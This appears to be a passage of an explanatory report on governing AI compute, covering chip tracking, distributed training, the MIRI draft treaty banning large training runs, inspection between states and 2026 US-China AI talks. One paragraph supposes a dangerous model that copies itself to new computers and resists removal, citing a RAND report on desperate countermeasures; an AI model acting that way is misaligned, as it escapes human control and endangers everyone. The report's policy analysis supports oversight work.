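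Smuggled chips may leave no sales records for investigators to follow. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that they may refuse to declare chips in military data centres. New chips are much easier to track because very few factories make them, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. This advantage may not last. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, control over manufacturing erodes by about 2032, as countries under export restrictions build their own factories and training across many sites improves. In the optimistic scenario, this happens by about 2036.

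Chips could also help prove where they are. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a chip an encrypted challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This can reveal that a chip has left the country where its owner registered it, but not what the chip is computing. Manufacturers would have to build the method into most new chips, and older ones would still lack it.

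Barnett suggests selling small customers remote access to chips instead of the chips themselves, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. This would make a gate easier to enforce but also give the owners of those data centres more power over everyone else's work.

### Training across many sites

Chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them close together. Researchers are finding ways for distant groups of chips to work together while exchanging less data. Companies have an ordinary use for this, combining data centres in different places, but it also weakens the assumption that a small site is harmless.

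*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors rule out every site too small for a large training run and concentrate on the rest. It acknowledges that a developer might split a large run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Inspectors would then have to visit many more sites or find out which ones were exchanging data.

Spreading a run out also wastes computing power, so it takes more chips in total. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that a registry covering a large share of the world's chips would be hard to evade this way. But newer methods can combine different types of chips, so older hardware missing from the registry could still contribute to a run. Distributed training therefore makes good chip records more important.

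If those records were not enough, Barnett would consider limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, extending monitoring to smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Monitoring smaller clusters would subject more ordinary businesses and universities to inspection.

### Training is easier to hold back than use

K2-Horizon's 758 gigabytes of weights would fit in the memory of ten H100s. A model of that size needs somewhat more memory to do useful work, but the chips required are still a tiny fraction of those Arden needs for its training run.

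A draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would exempt clusters from monitoring if they had no more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of full speed, they would take about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and 500 years for one of 10²⁶, so the rule would be a strong barrier to training. But the same chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run K2-Horizon. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster too small to be monitored.

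To control the use of such a model, authorities would have to monitor small clusters as well. They would need either to pick out dangerous uses, such as designing a weapon, from everything else people do with AI, or to check that chips ran only approved models. Ansari found almost no research on ways to govern how models are run.

A developer could offer to delete the model, but Barnett points out that the developer couldn't prove to a rival government that every copy was gone. Even if a tamper-proof log recorded every checkpoint and every copy on the training chips, someone might have reconstructed the weights from physical signals the chips gave off. The developer could do this more easily than an outside thief. If the weights had always been encrypted, destroying the keys would be better evidence of deletion, though it wouldn't rule out such a leak.

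Once a dangerous model exists, other governments have a reason to keep watching its developer indefinitely. If the model could also copy itself to new computers and resist removal, the options for stopping it would be desperate. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the internet worldwide or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and warns that even these might fail.

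### What a gate in one country buys

Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. Suppose a gate applies only to the leading closed developer, and its model turns out to be dangerous on the day it finishes training. If open-weight developers outside the gate stay that far behind, people will be able to download an equally dangerous model about four months later. The gate can't prevent that, but governments can use its test results as advance warning.

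Testing takes up part of the four months. The table shows how much time would be left to prepare, depending on how far behind the other developers are. The eight-month trial length is based on the laboratory trial with novices and includes the wait for results.

| Lag of the developers outside the gate | After a 30-day review | After a 60-day review | After an eight-month trial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
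| 4 months | 3 months | 2 months | None |
| 6 months | 5 months | 4 months | None |
| 12 months | 11 months | 10 months | 4 months |

Two or three months may be enough to repair known software flaws, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. The gate is also worth little if the testers keep a dangerous result to themselves, because the people who need to prepare may not hear of it in time.

The four-month figure describes overall performance, so it is only a rough guide to any particular danger. Open models could be much closer to closed ones in biology than in hacking, or the reverse. Developers sometimes tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which can make the lag look shorter than it is in practical work. A lag between releases also leaves out the time closed models spend inside their companies before release, so a gate that took effect at the end of training would give more warning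 than the figure suggests. Four months is also an average, and the next open model could take more or less time to catch up.

The figure also comes from a period when the leading developers were selling access to their models. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that in September, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models. If followers depend heavily on such output, holding a model back completely would slow them down too, and the lag would grow. Offering the model as a restricted service while withholding its weights would slow them less, because customers could still collect its output.

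Better security against theft would also lengthen the lag, since a follower with stolen weights has no lag. Restrictions on chips might lengthen it too. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips. But restrictions give China a reason to build chip factories, which would later make new chips harder to track.

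Bringing the developers closest behind under the same gate is the most effective way to gain time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

### How states could check on each other

Neither government would agree to a shared limit if it had to take the other's word for compliance. A state could begin by declaring its large clusters and letting inspectors visit them. Inspectors can already count chips and compare the total with purchase records and the site's power supply. These checks establish what is at the declared site, but not whether the state has undeclared sites.

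Checking what the declared chips do is harder. Inspectors need to tell training from the ordinary running of models and measure the size of each training run. Barnett says that chip-based methods are still mostly prototypes and demonstrations, and that they would have to resist attack by a government that owns the chips. Scher and colleagues therefore expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. If the two sides trusted none of the methods, they could disconnect the chips and let each other confirm that the power was off. This would be convincing but would end all useful work on those chips.

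Searches for undeclared clusters could combine satellite images, electricity data, chip sales records, tips from employees and short-notice inspections. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. At 1,200 watts each, 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips would use 12 megawatts before cooling, while ten chips would use 12 kilowatts, about as much as five electric kettles. A search therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a site that trains a large model, but it would almost certainly miss some of the machines that could run one.

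Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet, which is a reason to start keeping records early. No search can prove that none exist, and military sites would remain a particular problem. Barnett is somewhat encouraged by the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But chips are harder to monitor than missiles, because counting them doesn't show what they have computed.

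An international evaluation gate would also require each government to trust the other's test results. Governments would have to either give foreign testers access to their best models or accept a rival agency's word that a model passed. Testing inside encrypted hardware might allow access without revealing the weights, but rivals would still have to agree on what counts as a pass. A limit on compute avoids that question because inspectors only have to measure the size of a run.

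### A ban instead of a test

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on such limits. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

| Kind of training | Compute | Rule |
|---|---:|---|
| New models | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
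| Further training of existing models | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training between 10²² FLOP and the relevant ban | From 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Smaller runs | Below 10²² FLOP | Free of restrictions |

The ban on new models would start at a hundredth of the threshold in recent American bills. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10²⁴, are both above the ban's threshold. People could keep running models like these but could not train new ones of that size. Even the small models in the Deep Ignorance experiment, at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP each, would have needed approval, although they were meant to make AI safer.

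The separate limit on further training prevents a developer from taking a model already trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and adding almost 10²⁴ more. But Arden's reinforcement learning on 10,000 tasks took only 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the threshold for monitoring. The draft therefore restricts the amount of further training more than what the model learns from it.

Scher and colleagues prefer a ban because they don't believe that anyone could write an adequate test. Researchers can't reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, and nobody knows how to make a very advanced model share human values. They also think a test after training comes too late, because a model that fails the test already exists, and governments must then control its use as well as further training. Governments would also have to control the use of a model that could do much of AI research by itself,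 because it could find training methods that need less compute and so undermine the limit on compute.

Scher and colleagues want a ban to last, possibly for decades, so they also have to account for AI training becoming more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three years to restrict the same abilities. The draft therefore restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and allows only methods on an approved list for training above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

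A ban combined with the research restrictions has far greater downsides than a gate. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up beneficial abilities and the American lead, and that a government could misuse the tracking of researchers. They accept these downsides because they think superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this is unacceptable. Someone who worries mainly about AI helping a novice make a virus has much less reason to accept them, because tests of that danger, though weak, produce evidence.

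The ban still requires judgement about safety. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting it once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years and experts agreed that their methods worked. Officials would have to decide when those conditions had been met, much as a gatekeeper decides about one model. China and the United States would both have to agree to any change, so either could keep the ban in force alone. In an emergency, the draft's technical director could adjust the thresholds without their approval, but only for 30 days.

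Neither country could prevent the other from leaving the treaty. Existing chips would remain in place, so a government that openly left could resume large training runs fairly quickly. The coalition would respond with sanctions and, in extreme cases, with action to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no political will for such an agreement, and suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

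### Talks between the United States and China

By early December 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments had discussed AI risks but had not announced any limits on training or required tests. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that they had just held their first AI dialogue. At their Washington summit the same week, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November.

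An incident channel would matter only after something had gone wrong. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy specialist Paul Triolo thinks both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. The reports could still help a future gate, because inspectors need a record of the failures a company's tests missed to judge whether those tests work.

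The US-China discussions came closest to evaluation gates in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would make it easier for each government to interpret the other's results, but exchanging practices doesn't oblige anyone to run the tests or to hold back a model that fails.

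After the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that a human must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement Bessent described concerns how armies use AI, not which models companies may train or release.

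Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, told reporters before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Barnett recommends a smaller step. Through the existing dialogue, each government could tell the other where its major AI data centres are and how capable its unreleased models have become. Neither would have to stop a training run, but both would know better what inspectors would later need to check.
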